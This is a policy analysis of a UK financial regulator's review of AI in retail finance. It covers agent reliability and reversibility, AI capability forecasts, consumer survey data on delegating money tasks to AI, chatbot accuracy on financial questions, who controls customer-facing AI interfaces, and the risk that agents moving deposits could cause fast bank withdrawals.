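Errors matter more once AI can act. An agent that switched savings accounts correctly 99% of the time would far exceed METR's 50% reliability threshold, but a bank that used it for 100,000 switches would still make 1,000 mistakes. Some customers might lose only a few pounds of interest, but others could find their money locked away when they need it.

METR does not report a 99% horizon. Measuring one accurately would require many more tasks, all of them very short. This leaves a gap in the evidence that matters most to a bank, which needs to know how often its own system fails on its own customers. Mills similarly wrote that strong general performance does not guarantee reliability in the cases that matter most to consumers.

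A model may also be inconsistent, answering two similar questions differently because of a small change in wording or settings. This hardly matters when it drafts a marketing email. But if two customers with almost identical finances ask for help with arrears and only one gets a payment holiday, the firm may have to explain why, which it can't do unless it can reconstruct how the model reached each answer.

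Drift can undermine a system that passed its initial tests. A fraud model trained on last year's scams may miss new ones, and a chatbot may keep giving a product's old terms after they have changed. Firms therefore have to keep monitoring their systems, which costs money and requires specialists. Many firms that responded to the Cambridge survey had trouble finding and training people with AI skills.

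Human review is supposed to catch what the other controls miss, but Mills did not regard it as a simple safeguard. Reviewers may have too many cases, lack the information they need or trust the model too readily. An employee who has to review 300 recommendations in a six-hour shift has 72 seconds for each, and she will probably agree with most of them, especially if the AI has usually been right. Mills wanted firms to specify what reviewers see, when they can intervene and how they record a challenge.

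How far a firm automates an action will therefore depend heavily on whether it can undo that action. Mills expected routine and reversible work to become automatic first, with people approving or reviewing complex complaints and cases of possible fraud. Moving £500 between a customer's own instant-access accounts is easy to reverse, but surrendering the guaranteed income in a pension usually isn't. A sensible firm would keep a person involved in the pension decision even if its AI rarely made mistakes.

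How easily an action can be reversed also depends on how soon someone notices it. An agent that moves a customer's savings to an account with a slightly lower rate does little harm if someone notices the next day. If nobody notices for three years, the bank can move the money back but still has to work out the lost interest. Giving agents more freedom over reversible actions is safe only if somebody checks those actions soon enough to reverse them.

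### Slow institutions and fast forecasts

Mills had cautioned at the launch that habit and institutional inertia might make change incremental. Banks' old systems, long procurement processes and executives who answer personally for failures support that view. Costs may also slow banks down. Udinmwen reported that some AI researchers were spending as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents. A building society is unlikely to spend on that scale, and falling prices for a given level of capability do not help it much if it keeps wanting the newest models.

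Some influential forecasts of AI capability point the other way. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) cites the scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI can, by 2027, complete unaided tasks that would take people years, provided that growth in the length of tasks it can complete keeps accelerating.

Naam argues that such forecasts greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice. Naam compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with task lengths extrapolated from the same models' benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario overshot both companies' figures by a factor of more than 100, and Naam found that the gap was growing.

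This is a strong argument against treating benchmark results as descriptions of a working day, but it is weaker as a forecast for finance. Companies tend to give their agents difficult, messy problems, and if real-world ability also grows fast, a lower starting point only delays a given level of ability. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or a year and a half at METR's latest pace. The delay would be far longer if real-world ability grows much more slowly than benchmark scores, as Naam's comparison suggests.

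Slow adoption and fast progress could also occur together. A bank may take two years to approve a new model for use with customers, while the developer of a general-purpose AI service can offer that model to the public the day it is released. AI could then be much more autonomous in consumers' hands than inside the firms they deal with, if consumers want to use it that way. Mills's monitoring would miss this if it tracked only authorised firms.

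### Which assumptions have aged

Mills's account of task length became outdated fastest. In July he wrote of early signs that AI might reach week-long tasks, and less than five months later METR reported that it had. The Cambridge figures, from the spring, also predate the models that METR tested in November, so they describe how firms used an earlier generation of AI.

Mills's discussion of AI that speeds up AI research has also dated. He described this as uncertain and called its strongest version, in which AI improves itself with little human input, contested. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Newsroom America also mentions a heavily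 redacted November study in which METR claimed that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

Mills's partial version is therefore already under way, though OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than its figures for code and experiments suggest, because research has many other bottlenecks. Its staff still set priorities and decide which results to pursue. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that OpenAI's chief scientist hopes for a slowdown, so faster progress is partly a choice that developers or governments could reverse.

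The FCA should now give more weight than Mills did to the possibility of AGI by 2030, though it remains uncertain and his decision in July not to assume it was reasonable. His assumptions about controls have held up better. The November results on judgement support his view that capable models still need checking, and his expectation that few parts of finance will become fully autonomous remains plausible.

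### What different paths would mean for the plan

Mills argued that regulators should plan for a wide range of outcomes and cited two sets of scenarios. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, gives policymakers five scenarios for testing their plans, ranging from a slowdown in AI progress to a rapid acceleration. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, published in February, considers four ways AI capability could advance or stall. It ties further progress to computing power and data, more efficient algorithms, and breakthroughs in areas such as memory, continual learning and causal reasoning.

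If AI progress slowed, most financial AI might stay at levels 1 to 3. The Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime would continue to work well, according to Mills's ratings, and expensive standards for agents might have few users. The perimeter review would still be worthwhile, because people already ask chatbots about their pensions. Firms would keep changing for several years as they learned to use the models they already had.

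If progress continues at roughly its recent pace, the plan fits reasonably well. Many firms could reach level 4 by 2030, and some customers would let agents act within limits. The FCA would have time to study early deployments and publish guidance, but it would need to start the slower work soon, before level 4 is common, because shared standards for agents need agreement across the industry and any change to the regulatory perimeter needs the Treasury.

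Rapid acceleration would strain the plan most, because Mills's third recommendation has the FCA monitor firms and gather evidence before adapting its rules. Suppose agents became reliable enough to manage household finances in early 2028 and millions of people adopted them within a year. A supervisor who spotted a problem in summer 2028 might not have new guidance ready until 2029, and legislation would take longer. The FCA could prepare by deciding in advance what evidence would trigger action and drafting temporary limits on irreversible transactions by agents. It could also ask the Treasury now what emergency powers the Treasury would grant, without committing either of them to a forecast.

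## Whether consumers would delegate to AI and gain from it

Agents could spread to millions of households within a year only if people were willing to use them. Mills found little evidence on whether they would be, so he commissioned research. FCA researchers first ran eight focus groups in London and Leeds between 10 and 18 March 2026, which helped shape the survey Yonder ran in April. Yonder's *AI Consumer Research* reports the answers of 5,026 people with a day-to-day bank account, which 98% of UK adults have. Yonder drew them from its online panel and set quotas for age, gender, ethnicity, region, housing tenure and internet ability.

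### What people said

Of all respondents, 67% used AI for some purpose. Among those who did at least one financial task, such as budgeting or reviewing a pension, 16% used AI to help. Most of these users still made the decision themselves. AI summarised or explained something for 72% of them, and 61% asked it what they should do. About a quarter uploaded personal data or documents such as bank statements, and 14% gave AI ongoing access to their data, accounts or software.

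To find out whether people would go further, Yonder showed each respondent one of five imaginary services in three versions. In the first, AI reviews the customer's finances and makes recommendations. In the second, it can also act, but asks permission each time. In the third, it acts alone, following instructions or goals the customer set in advance. The table shows how many people said they would "definitely" or "probably" use each one.

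| Service | AI recommends | AI acts with permission | AI acts alone within limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving money between accounts | 24% | 21% | 16% |
| Switching financial products | 39% | 31% | 21% |
| Managing insurance | 46% | 39% | 24% |
| Borrowing and credit | 35% | 31% | 21% |
| Saving and investing | 34% | 28% | 20% |
| All respondents | 36% | 30% | 20% |

Yonder numbered these versions levels 1, 2 and 3, but the numbers don't correspond to those in Mills's autonomy spectrum. Yonder's level 1 is closest to Mills's level 3, where AI recommends and a person decides. Yonder's level 2 matches Mills's level 4, where the customer is an approver, and its level 3 matches Mills's level 5, where the customer is an observer. The 20% therefore refers to the most autonomous kind of service Mills described.

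In his executive summary, Mills wrote that a fifth of adults would let AI decide for them, and that demand was greatest for complex or important choices, such as those about debt, pensions and investments. The table doesn't support the second claim. People were most willing to delegate insurance, while willingness to delegate borrowing and investing was close to the average. The claim about complex choices seems to be based on how people use AI now, which is mainly to explain things. But people who want help understanding a pension may not want AI to manage it.

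Among respondents, 68% were concerned about misuse of their data, 67% about being left unprotected if something went wrong, and 65% about a few large companies gaining too much power over people's finances. These figures count anyone who chose 5, 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale, so they include fairly mild concern. Yonder also listed 12 possible benefits of using AI for day-to-day money management, and 45% of respondents saw none.

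Mills sorted consumers into four groups by how confident they felt using AI and whether they trusted it to admit ignorance or avoid misleading them. The largest group, the sceptics (43%), had neither confidence nor trust. The cautious (31%) were confident but did not trust it, and the optimists (19%) were confident and did. Mills called the remaining 7%, who trusted AI but lacked confidence using it, "over reliant". The answers don't fully support that label, because some of these people may hardly use AI at all.

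Yonder's separate analysis of people who use AI at least monthly is more worrying. Of the 1,114 who trusted AI to admit ignorance and avoid misleading them, 51% would use the fully autonomous service, compared with 21% of the 1,575 who did not. The trusting group made up about 570 of the roughly 1,000 respondents willing to delegate fully, so more than half of the apparent demand comes from people who may be slow to notice an agent's mistakes. This group was also about twice as likely to believe, wrongly, that they could complain about bad advice from a general-purpose tool.

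### How much weight the 20% can bear

Sampling error accounts for little of the uncertainty. For a random sample, the 95% margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 5,026), or 1.1 percentage points, putting the true share between about 19% and 21%. But Yonder used an online panel, not a random sample. People who volunteer for such panels are probably more comfortable with technology than the average account holder, and quotas correct only for the characteristics they cover.

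The margins of error are wider for each service because only about 1,000 people judged each one. The gap between insurance (24%) and switching products (21%) could easily be due to chance, but the gap between insurance and moving money (16%) probably isn't.

One much-repeated finding is far less certain. Yonder reported that nearly half of those seeking debt advice had used AI to help (45%, according to Corporate Adviser). But Yonder's chart shows that only about 2% of the sample, or some 100 people, had sought debt advice in the past year, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 55%.

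The main weakness is that respondents were judging a description. Yonder told them that the agent would follow rules they had set and tell them what it did. The description did not give a provider or a price, or say how often the agent made mistakes and who would pay for them. Respondents could imagine a service that worked well, and saying yes did not commit them to using it. Even so, only 4% said they would definitely use the autonomous version and 16% said they probably would, while 41% said they definitely would not.

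Another answer in the same survey casts doubt on the 20%. Only 13% told Yonder they would give an AI real-time access to their banking and financial data, which most of these services would need. An agent can't keep someone out of overdraft, for example, without seeing the account. Even if everyone in the 13% was also in the 20%, about a third of the people willing to let AI act alone had not agreed to that access.

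The order of the questions may also explain some of the fall from 36% to 20%. Everyone saw the versions in order of increasing autonomy, so they judged the last one after two less autonomous ones and may have reacted to the contrast.

The survey could also understate future demand, since people may struggle to judge an unfamiliar product from a one-paragraph description. Among people who had used AI, 28% said they would use the autonomous version, and Mills inferred that behaviour could shift quickly as the technology improves and concerns are addressed. That is possible, but people who like new technology were probably the first to try AI, so their experience with it may not be what made them willing.

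Other surveys give very different figures for present use. In City AM's *The Debate*, Lloyds Banking Group reported that over half of UK adults, more than 28 million people, had used AI for financial tasks in the past year. Lloyds was about to launch its own AI assistant, but the wording of the survey questions probably explains more of the gap. Someone who asked ChatGPT about a tax code once in the past year would count in the Lloyds figure, but might not tell Yonder that she "currently" uses AI for tax. In September 2025 Yonder surveyed 4,189 adults for the consumer organisation Which?, and 17% said they relied on AI for financial advice.

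Use also varies with age. RED C's *Britain’s AI Finance Divide* (2026) found that 37% of Generation Z had used AI tools to help make financial decisions. All these figures concern asking AI for help, so they are weak evidence of how many people would let it move their money.

### What people could gain

Mills argued that many people lose money because comparing products and acting on the results takes effort, and that an agent could take over most of that effort. A customer might first ask whether she is paying too much for insurance. The agent could explain her policy, compare it with others and point out exclusions. Later, it could switch her to a better policy within limits she had set. Mills thought the greatest benefit would be that people could get good outcomes without being financially skilled or constantly engaged.

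He had several shortfalls in mind. Besides the 9% of people who take regulated advice, the FCA's figures show that:

- 84% of adults have some general insurance, but only 30% have protection policies such as life or income protection;
- 28% of renters insure their belongings;
- 35% of adults hold investments;
- 61% of people with at least £10,000 they could invest keep all or most of it in cash.

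Switching is also low in several markets.

These figures do not show how many people are making a mistake. A single person with no dependants may not need life insurance, and someone about to buy a house is right to keep her deposit in cash. An agent that treated every gap as a reason to sell a product would leave some customers worse off.

The case is clearest for savings, because a higher rate on an equally safe and accessible account is better. An extra percentage point on the £300 billion in low-interest accounts would earn savers £3 billion a year before tax, and that increase looks achievable. *Can AI really find you the best savings deal?* (Jenkin, 2026) reports that the average instant-access account paid 2.4% in March 2026, while the best paid 5% on small balances and Chase paid 4.5% with a temporary bonus.

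Savers would probably gain much less than £3 billion. They would gain £600 million if 20% of the money moved, in line with Yonder's most optimistic reading, and about £120 million if only the "definitely" group acted. Even these estimates may be too high, because only 9% of people aged 65 to 74 and 7% of those over 75 would use an autonomous agent, and older people tend to have more savings. People also need some of the £300 billion where it is, for example to pay next week's bills.

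Most of this gain would come at the banks' expense, so it would not make the country £3 billion richer. Banks use cheap deposits to fund loans. Mills noted that if savers moved their money more readily, banks might have to rethink their pricing and funding, which could affect lending to small businesses. Banks might also stop using high introductory rates to attract new savers once AI agents could find every offer and move savers' money elsewhere when the bonus ended.

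Savers could get most of the benefit without a fully autonomous agent. Someone with £10,000 earning almost nothing would gain about £450 in a year by moving once to an account paying 4.5%. Moving again for another quarter of a percentage point would add £25. Monitoring still matters when a bonus expires, since the Chase rate would then fall to 2.25% and the saver would lose £225 a year in interest. But an agent could warn the saver and ask for approval to switch, which is level 4 on Mills's spectrum and more popular with Yonder's respondents than full autonomy.

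### How often the answers are wrong

These gains depend partly on AI giving people correct information. In July 2026 Which? put 15 common money questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity and to Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. The questions covered pensions, debt, investing, saving, insurance, equity release, tax and mortgages. Specialists at Which? marked each answer out of 20 on five criteria, including accuracy. Gemini scored 67% for accuracy, Copilot 66%, AI Overviews 61%, and ChatGPT and Perplexity 58% each.

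These are average marks, and an answer could lose marks for leaving out a risk, so Gemini's 67% does not mean that a third of its answers were wrong. But some errors were clear. ChatGPT named a savings product that did not exist and told people to trace lost pensions through a service that had closed. Copilot and AI Overviews gave capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024. The tools did well on questions with general, easily found answers, such as how equity release works or how much the state pension is worth.

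Google objected that 15 questions were not a representative sample. OpenAI said its own tests, with ChatGPT's search tool switched on, gave different results. Both points are reasonable. Which? also sells a money guidance service that competes with free chatbots. Josh Wilson, who ran the test, conceded to Rowe in *Can AI replace financial advice?* that it was a snapshot and that the companies keep changing their tools. But he argued that even if only one user in 20 received answers like these, the scope for harm would be enormous.

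The harm from a wrong answer depends on what the user would otherwise have done. When Jenkin, who writes about savings for Which?, asked ChatGPT where to put £25,000, it gave the interest rate on a Marcus account as 4.5%, when the actual rate was 3.75%. A saver who moved £10,000 there would have earned £75 a year less than she expected, but £375 more than in an account that paid nothing. ChatGPT also gave the compensation scheme's limit for deposits as £85,000, three months after it had risen to £120,000, but this error would, if anything, have made a saver too careful.

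Other mistakes are more expensive. In its September 2025 test of six tools, Which? asked how to invest "my £25k annual ISA allowance". The allowance for these tax-free accounts is £20,000, but neither ChatGPT nor Copilot corrected the figure, and both gave advice that could have led the user to break the tax rules. A human adviser would almost certainly have noticed the error. People who don't know the allowance are the most likely to misstate it, and they can't tell when a reply relies on the wrong figure.

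*Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (2026) examined a related weakness using questions about Indian finance. When the researchers gave models properly labelled data, three models made only 7 errors in 126 answers. When they supplied a single unlabelled figure, the models tended to use it as if it were the right one, and seven of the eight tested were wrong in 69% to 90% of their answers. The researchers designed the questions to expose this problem, so ordinary users should see far fewer errors. But the result suggests that models' errors may come less from bad arithmetic than from failing to establish what a number means or who the user is. Similarly, when Which? did not say that the user was British, several tools gave answers suited to Americans.

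Developers have released stronger models since July, and these probably no longer make some of the same errors. But better reasoning will not help if the tool relies on an outdated web page or the user leaves out something important.

### Relying on AI too much

People may not act on a wrong answer from AI. Yonder asked users what they had done after AI helped them with a financial product. Depending on the product, 62% to 80% said they had compared its advice with other information, and 14% to 25% said they had followed its suggestion. However, people probably exaggerate how carefully they check things.

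Citizens Advice, a charity that provides regulated debt advice, told the Review about less cautious consumers. Some clients, it said, refused to believe its advisers when a chatbot had said something different, and others had already acted on bad answers and been harmed. The charity did not say how many, and advisers mostly see people who already have problems, so their reports can't show how common such cases are. The reports are still some of the best evidence that AI answers have harmed people, because the advisers saw the consequences directly.

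Mills linked these reports to the "continued influence effect", in which false information keeps shaping people's decisions after someone corrects it. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a man that he can ignore a court letter about a debt. An adviser may convince him this is false, but he may still feel that the letter isn't urgent.

The only attempt to count the harm comes from Uswitch, a price comparison site. Its *Five million Brits harmed by wrong AI advice* (2026) is based on an Opinium survey of 2,000 adults in July. Five million is roughly one adult in eleven, so about 180 respondents must have reported harm. The figure covers health as well as money, and relies on respondents knowing both that the advice was wrong and that it caused the harm.

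However, the Money Advice Trust's *Our services help more than 216,000 people tackle £2.9bn of debt* states that the charity became the most-cited provider of debt advice content on tools such as ChatGPT in 2025. A citation doesn't guarantee a correct answer, but some people who would never ring a debt charity are probably getting its advice through a chatbot. In Yonder's survey, 31% of AI users saw a benefit in not having to discuss financial difficulties with another person.

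Mills also warned that people who let AI decide for them may gradually lose the ability to judge its decisions. One focus group member did not want to "become brain dead". Mills cited a 2025 study by Kosmyna and colleagues of people writing essays with ChatGPT, and a 2026 paper in which Shaw and Nave describe "cognitive surrender" to AI. Writing essays differs greatly from managing a pension, so the essay study is weak evidence about finance. Mills suggested that people with a reliable agent might not need much financial skill. That may be true while the agent works, but they would need the skill if it failed or started serving someone else's interests.

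Personalised manipulation is a more serious possibility, though Mills only argued that it could happen and did not measure it. Companies already use defaults, prompts and awkward cancellation pages to influence customers. With AI, a company could learn which of these works best on each person and adjust it as they interact. It might find that one customer gives up cancelling when she reads about lost benefits, and that another gives up when the form is long. Neither would see how the company treated the other, which would make the practice hard to detect. An agent that worked only for the customer could filter out such pressure, but whether she has one depends partly on who controls the AI she uses.

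### Who might miss out

Willingness to delegate rises with income. In households with less than £15,000 a year, 14% of people would use the autonomous service, compared with 25% in those with £100,000 or more. Financially vulnerable people are an exception, at 28%. They may hope for more from an agent because money causes them more stress, but they also have less to fall back on, so an agent that moved £200 on the wrong day could make them miss a rent payment.

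Mills feared a two-tier market in which people who pay for the best AI get better answers and deals. In Yonder's survey, 11% of AI users paid for a tool outside work. The fear is plausible, but Which? tested only free versions and Mills did not compare them with paid ones, so the size of any gap in financial answers is unclear. The gap may be negligible for a simple question about the state pension, but it could matter much more for an agent that has to monitor ten accounts.

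Consumers also face barriers other than price. Citizens Advice pointed out that 1.6 million adults have no phone, tablet or laptop, and that 1.9 million households struggle to afford their mobile contract. In its response to the Review, Which? also pointed to people who opt out of sharing their data. They may get worse offers, even if they have the devices they need, because an insurer or lender knows less about them.

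Some people could lose out even if they never use AI. Respondents to the call for input warned that personalised insurance prices could weaken risk pooling, in which low-risk customers partly subsidise high-risk ones. Similarly, if agents moved their users' savings to the best accounts, banks might try to recover the cost from customers who did not switch. Yonder's figures suggest that many of those customers would be old or poor.

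### A free public service

Mills's seventh recommendation addresses this inequality. He asked the FCA to consider bringing organisations together to develop a free AI service that provides reliable financial information, guidance and support. It could help with debt, pensions, savings, complaints and fraud, and direct people to specialist help. Mills argued that access to good support should not depend on being able to pay for the most capable models. He also pointed out that the FCA must by law have regard to consumers' differing levels of experience and their need for timely, accurate information.

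Who would run the service is undecided. Mills thought the FCA might be able to act alone, depending on its resources and how it interprets its powers, but he preferred a partnership. The Money and Pensions Service, a public body that provides free guidance, could take the main operational role, with the FCA as convenor and sponsor. The partners could connect existing services through one interface, commission an outside company, or let industry build the service under public-interest governance. Mills left the partners to work out the funding. Industry funding would save public money, but banks might be reluctant to pay for a tool that recommended their customers move their savings elsewhere.

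The government already has a narrower model in its Gov.uk chatbot. According to Which?, the chatbot draws only on official guidance, links each point to its source and is not allowed to act as a professional adviser on tax, financial or legal matters. A financial service built this way would be unlikely to invent a savings account or quote an old tax rate, provided that officials kept the guidance up to date. But it would be less useful than ChatGPT to someone choosing between three funds. Mills's proposal covers guidance rather than regulated advice, so it would narrow the advice gap but not close it.

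Debt may be the hardest subject for such a service to handle. Credit Connect's *Generative AI with human oversight could transform debt advice sector* (2026) reports on a study funded by the Money and Pensions Service and carried out by the Money Advice Liaison Group and the AI company Wyser. The study concluded that the sector could not introduce self-service AI without robust safeguards, because debt cases are complex and many clients are vulnerable. The public service could start by explaining letters and preparing people to see an adviser, and leave the choice of a debt solution to the adviser.

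It is also uncertain how many people would use a public service. When Yonder asked what would make people more likely to use AI for their finances, 32% chose clear rules to protect them and 30% chose a proven record of accuracy, but only 10% chose a recommendation from an impartial expert. A public body could publish its error rates and offer a complaints process, which might attract more people than an official logo. It could also reach people who never visit the official service by making its guidance easy for commercial chatbots to use.

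The FCA's support for the idea is unclear. This may be the one recommendation that Rusu did not count in October as part of the regulator's current work. The FCA's chief executive returned to the subject on 30 November in a speech, *Financial capability in a digital age* (Rathi, 2026). Mills's recommendation doesn't include the operator, budget or launch date that a firm commitment to the service would need.

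## Who would control the AI that customers use

A free public service would have to compete with assistants owned by technology companies, banks and comparison sites. In the final report, Mills argued that control of the interface between customers and AI will become a major source of market power in retail finance. The interface is the app or assistant that interprets what a customer wants and shows her options. If she asks for better home insurance and it suggests three insurers, she will probably not consider any others.

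About 9 million UK adults, or 16%, already ask general-purpose AI apps financial questions, but Yonder's survey suggests that they have little influence yet over routine shopping. Among people who had shopped for or switched a product in the past year, 34% of investors and 29% of pension savers used AI to help, compared with only 8% of those buying home or vehicle insurance. Comparison sites already make it fairly easy to compare insurance, so AI may have less to add there. Mills expected AI to coexist with older routes in 2030 and saw room for firms that deliberately offer a human service.

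### Five possible interfaces

Mills described five kinds of interface. The incentives in the table are partly inferred from how each kind of company makes money now.

| Interface | Who narrows the choice of providers | Owner's likely incentive | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone operating system | Apple or Google, through a built-in assistant | Keep people using the phone's own services and charge firms for access | Firms that reject the terms disappear from view |
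| General-purpose AI app | The AI company | Earn subscriptions, referral fees or payments for placement | A company outside financial regulation steers financial choices |
| Bank app | The bank | Keep the customer and sell her its own products | Customers see few rival products and switch less |
| Comparison site or other aggregator | The aggregator, from the firms connected to it | Earn commission on sales | The search looks broader than it is |
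| Customer's own agent | The agent, within limits she sets | Depends on who supplies it and how they are paid | Firms refuse it access, so it works from partial data |

AI assistants built into phones could spread fastest. Mills pointed to Apple Pay and Google Pay, which grew quickly because they were built into devices people already carried. Customers who pay by phone still have accounts with their bank, but they see its app less often. If the phone's assistant also chose their savings accounts, the bank would have to compete for Apple's or Google's attention as well as its customers'.

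Banks have good reasons to build their own assistants. British banks were ahead of their European rivals in trialling agents for customer-facing tasks, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). A bank has records of a customer's salary and bills, so its assistant could warn her of a shortfall that ChatGPT would miss without that data. But if she had £10,000 earning almost nothing, the bank would lose money if its assistant told her that a rival paid 4.5%. Mills thought banks would have little incentive to tell customers about better rates elsewhere unless regulation, competition or customers' expectations pushed them.

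The customer's own agent looks best for her in principle, since it could search the whole market in her interest. But its independence is doubtful, because most people will get their agent from a company such as OpenAI or Meta rather than build one. That company would have the same incentives as the provider of an AI app. She may also find it hard to switch agents, even if her agent makes it easy to switch banks, because one that has learned her spending habits and risk tolerance over three years works better than a new one.

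### Three ways to connect agents to firms

An interface's reach across the market depends on its connections to financial firms. Mills distinguished between connections made through direct deals, private gateways and open standards.

In a direct deal, one firm connects its service to one AI platform. Aviva launched an insurance app inside ChatGPT in March 2026. Mills also cited NatWest, which announced a home-buying service in April, as a bank that had integrated with an outside AI interface. Such deals are quick to arrange and can work smoothly, but a customer who asks ChatGPT about insurance and gets Aviva's app has consulted only one insurer. Large firms can also negotiate better terms than small ones.

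A private gateway is an intermediary that already connects to many firms. OpenAI used one in May 2026, when it let some American subscribers link their financial accounts to ChatGPT through Plaid, a company that collects data from banks. Plaid gave it access to more than 12,000 institutions (Quartz, 2026), and connecting to each one separately would have taken OpenAI years. At launch, ChatGPT could analyse balances, investments and debts but could not move money. The gateway's owner decides which firms can join, what they pay and, if the gateway is a comparison site, how they rank.

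MoneySuperMarket's app in ChatGPT combines these two models. The comparison site made a direct deal with OpenAI, and its app lets users reach many providers at once. This puts two companies between the customer and an insurer. OpenAI influences whether ChatGPT uses MoneySuperMarket, and MoneySuperMarket decides which insurers to include. A conventional comparison page shows a list, but a chatbot may give the customer a single paragraph that doesn't show which insurers were left out.

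With open standards, any qualifying firm or agent can connect on similar terms. Open Banking works this way for payment accounts, and Open Finance would extend this to other products. Open standards give small firms the best chance of being seen and make it easier for customers to change agents. But standards take time to agree, and Mills warned that firms have strong commercial reasons to capture the interface in the meantime.

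A firm can also voluntarily let customers' own agents use its platform, as Robinhood has decided to do for trading. That access doesn't enable an agent to move the customer to a broker that keeps its systems closed.

The arrival of Meta's Muse made access an active dispute in the UK. Muse is a personal agent that manages email, books travel, shops and compares prices. *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks* (Ingham, 2026) reports that Muse had more than 11 million users in the United States and Canada before its British launch. Meta launched it in the UK on 24 November without access to bank accounts, and says it is talking to regulators about adding financial functions lawfully.

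Many British banks are restricting agents, according to FintecDaily's *Meta(META.US)个人AI助理Muse登陆英国惹恼金融业* (2026). Some say they will block third parties they suspect of acting without the customer's consent or without FCA authorisation. The digital bank Starling says its terms forbid customers from sharing security details with any third party, human or otherwise. American banks are also limiting agents as competition for deposits intensifies, according to International Business Times' *Banks are closing the door to AI agents* (2026).

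A bank that blocks an unknown program from logging in with a customer's password is protecting the customer, but it is also protecting its own cheap deposits, and outsiders can't easily tell which motive matters more. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the FCA's November statement asks banks to consider whether they should accept payments that an agent instructs. This leaves banks considerable discretion. The FCA could limit abuse of it by requiring banks to publish their reasons for refusing agents and to apply the same tests to their own commercial partners.

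### If agents moved deposits every day

Easier switching could damage small firms most in the deposit market. Mills reported that many respondents expected AI to increase switching sharply, and that some feared agents could make banking more fragile by moving savings between institutions instantly. He did not model this effect.

A hypothetical building society, a lender owned by its members, has £1 billion of their savings and £70 million of capital. Old accounts paying 2% hold £600 million of the savings, and newer ones paying 4% hold the other £400 million. The society has lent £870 million in mortgages at 5% and keeps £200 million in cash and similar assets that earn 3.75%. It receives £51 million of interest a year and pays savers £28 million. After £17 million of running costs, it makes a profit of £6 million.

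If some savers in the old accounts get agents that check every day for a better rate, the society must also pay them 4% to keep their money. The table assumes it can do this without raising the rate for everyone else.

| Share of the £600 million that agents control | Extra interest a year | Profit or loss | Rise in mortgage rates needed to restore profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | £1.9 million | £4.1 million profit | 0.22 percentage points |
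| 50% | £6 million | Nil | 0.69 percentage points |
| 100% | £12 million | £6 million loss | 1.38 percentage points |

Of Yonder's respondents, 16% would let AI move money between their accounts by itself. At that level of adoption, the society would lose about a third of its profit but survive comfortably. The loss may be smaller in the near future because older savers are less willing to use agents.

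At 50%, raising every mortgage rate by 0.69 percentage points would cost someone with a £150,000 loan about £1,030 a year. But the society can't raise rates on fixed deals until they end. If a quarter of its loans came up for renewal this year, it would have to raise the rates on those by about 2.8 points, and borrowers would go elsewhere, perhaps with the help of their own agents. The society would more likely cut costs, lend less or accept lower profits.

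At 100%, it would lose £6 million a year. If regulators required it to keep at least £50 million of capital, its capital would fall to that minimum in just over three years, and it would probably merge with a larger society well before then.

Refusing to match the better rate could be worse. If agents withdrew £300 million in a week, the society would use up its £200 million of liquid assets and need another £100 million. It can't ask homeowners to repay their mortgages early, so it would have to borrow against those mortgages from other lenders or the Bank of England. International liquidity rules assume that about 5% of stable, insured retail deposits leave during a 30-day crisis, which here would be £50 million. That assumption is based on how people have behaved in the past, and it might not hold once agents move the money.

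The same speed could help the society grow. If it offered the best rate in the country for an afternoon, it could attract £300 million without advertising or opening a branch. But it couldn't lend that much quickly, and the money might leave the next day.

### Healthy competition or fragile banks

The case for welcoming this is that the society profited by paying half the going rate to savers who hadn't noticed. It used the difference to fund cheaper mortgages or cover its own costs. Some respondents told Mills that firms relying on habit and inertia, rather than creating real value, would suffer most. Mukherjee's column *AI agents are coming for your bank's easy money* (2026) similarly declared that the days of easy money from customer inertia were over. A society that already paid all its savers a competitive rate would have little to fear from agents and might gain customers.

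Large banks also have a lot of cheap deposits to lose. Customers of three American banks, JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo, keep roughly $1.6 trillion in accounts that earn them nothing, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits* (2026). Paying 3% on all of it would cost the banks $48 billion a year, although customers need some of that money for bills and would not move it. In Britain, McKinsey's Megha Kansal told a source cited by FintecDaily that moving part of the country's surplus deposits to better-paying products would considerably affect banks' revenue.

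The chief economist of Apollo, an American investment company, thinks the danger goes beyond profits. According to 华尔街见闻's *“AI代理时代”的银行危机*, he warned that agents could set off bank runs by moving household cash from accounts paying the US average of 0.1% to ones paying 3% to 5%. Banks would lose much of the cheap deposits that fund their loans. Vigna (2026), in *Those sleepy deposits that are 90% of your customers are waking up*, thought this warning only slightly premature. Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, reported that technical hurdles and depositors' inertia make such runs unlikely any time soon.

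Paying savers more is mostly a transfer from banks and borrowers to savers, and a regulator has little reason to prevent it. Money that moves to another bank can still be lent there. The speed of withdrawals is more dangerous, because a sound lender can fail if it has to repay savers faster than borrowers repay it. Deposit insurance would not fully solve this, because it reassures savers who fear that a bank will fail but gives them no reason to stay when another insured bank pays more.

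Lenders can reduce the danger without blocking agents. Our society could pay 4.2% on an account that requires 90 days' notice, and a good agent would recommend it to someone who didn't need the money soon. Regulators could also require banks whose depositors use agents to hold more liquid assets. That would make lending somewhat more expensive, but it would address the speed of withdrawals and leave savers free to look for better rates.

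Mills asked financial regulators to pay specific attention to building societies and credit unions because they depend heavily on deposits and have fewer other sources of income. He did not assess how many might have to merge. The request is sensible but rather thin, since regulators could easily start measuring the risk by asking each society how much of its funding comes from savers on low rates and how its profits would change if half of those savers moved their money.

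### How AI agents choose products

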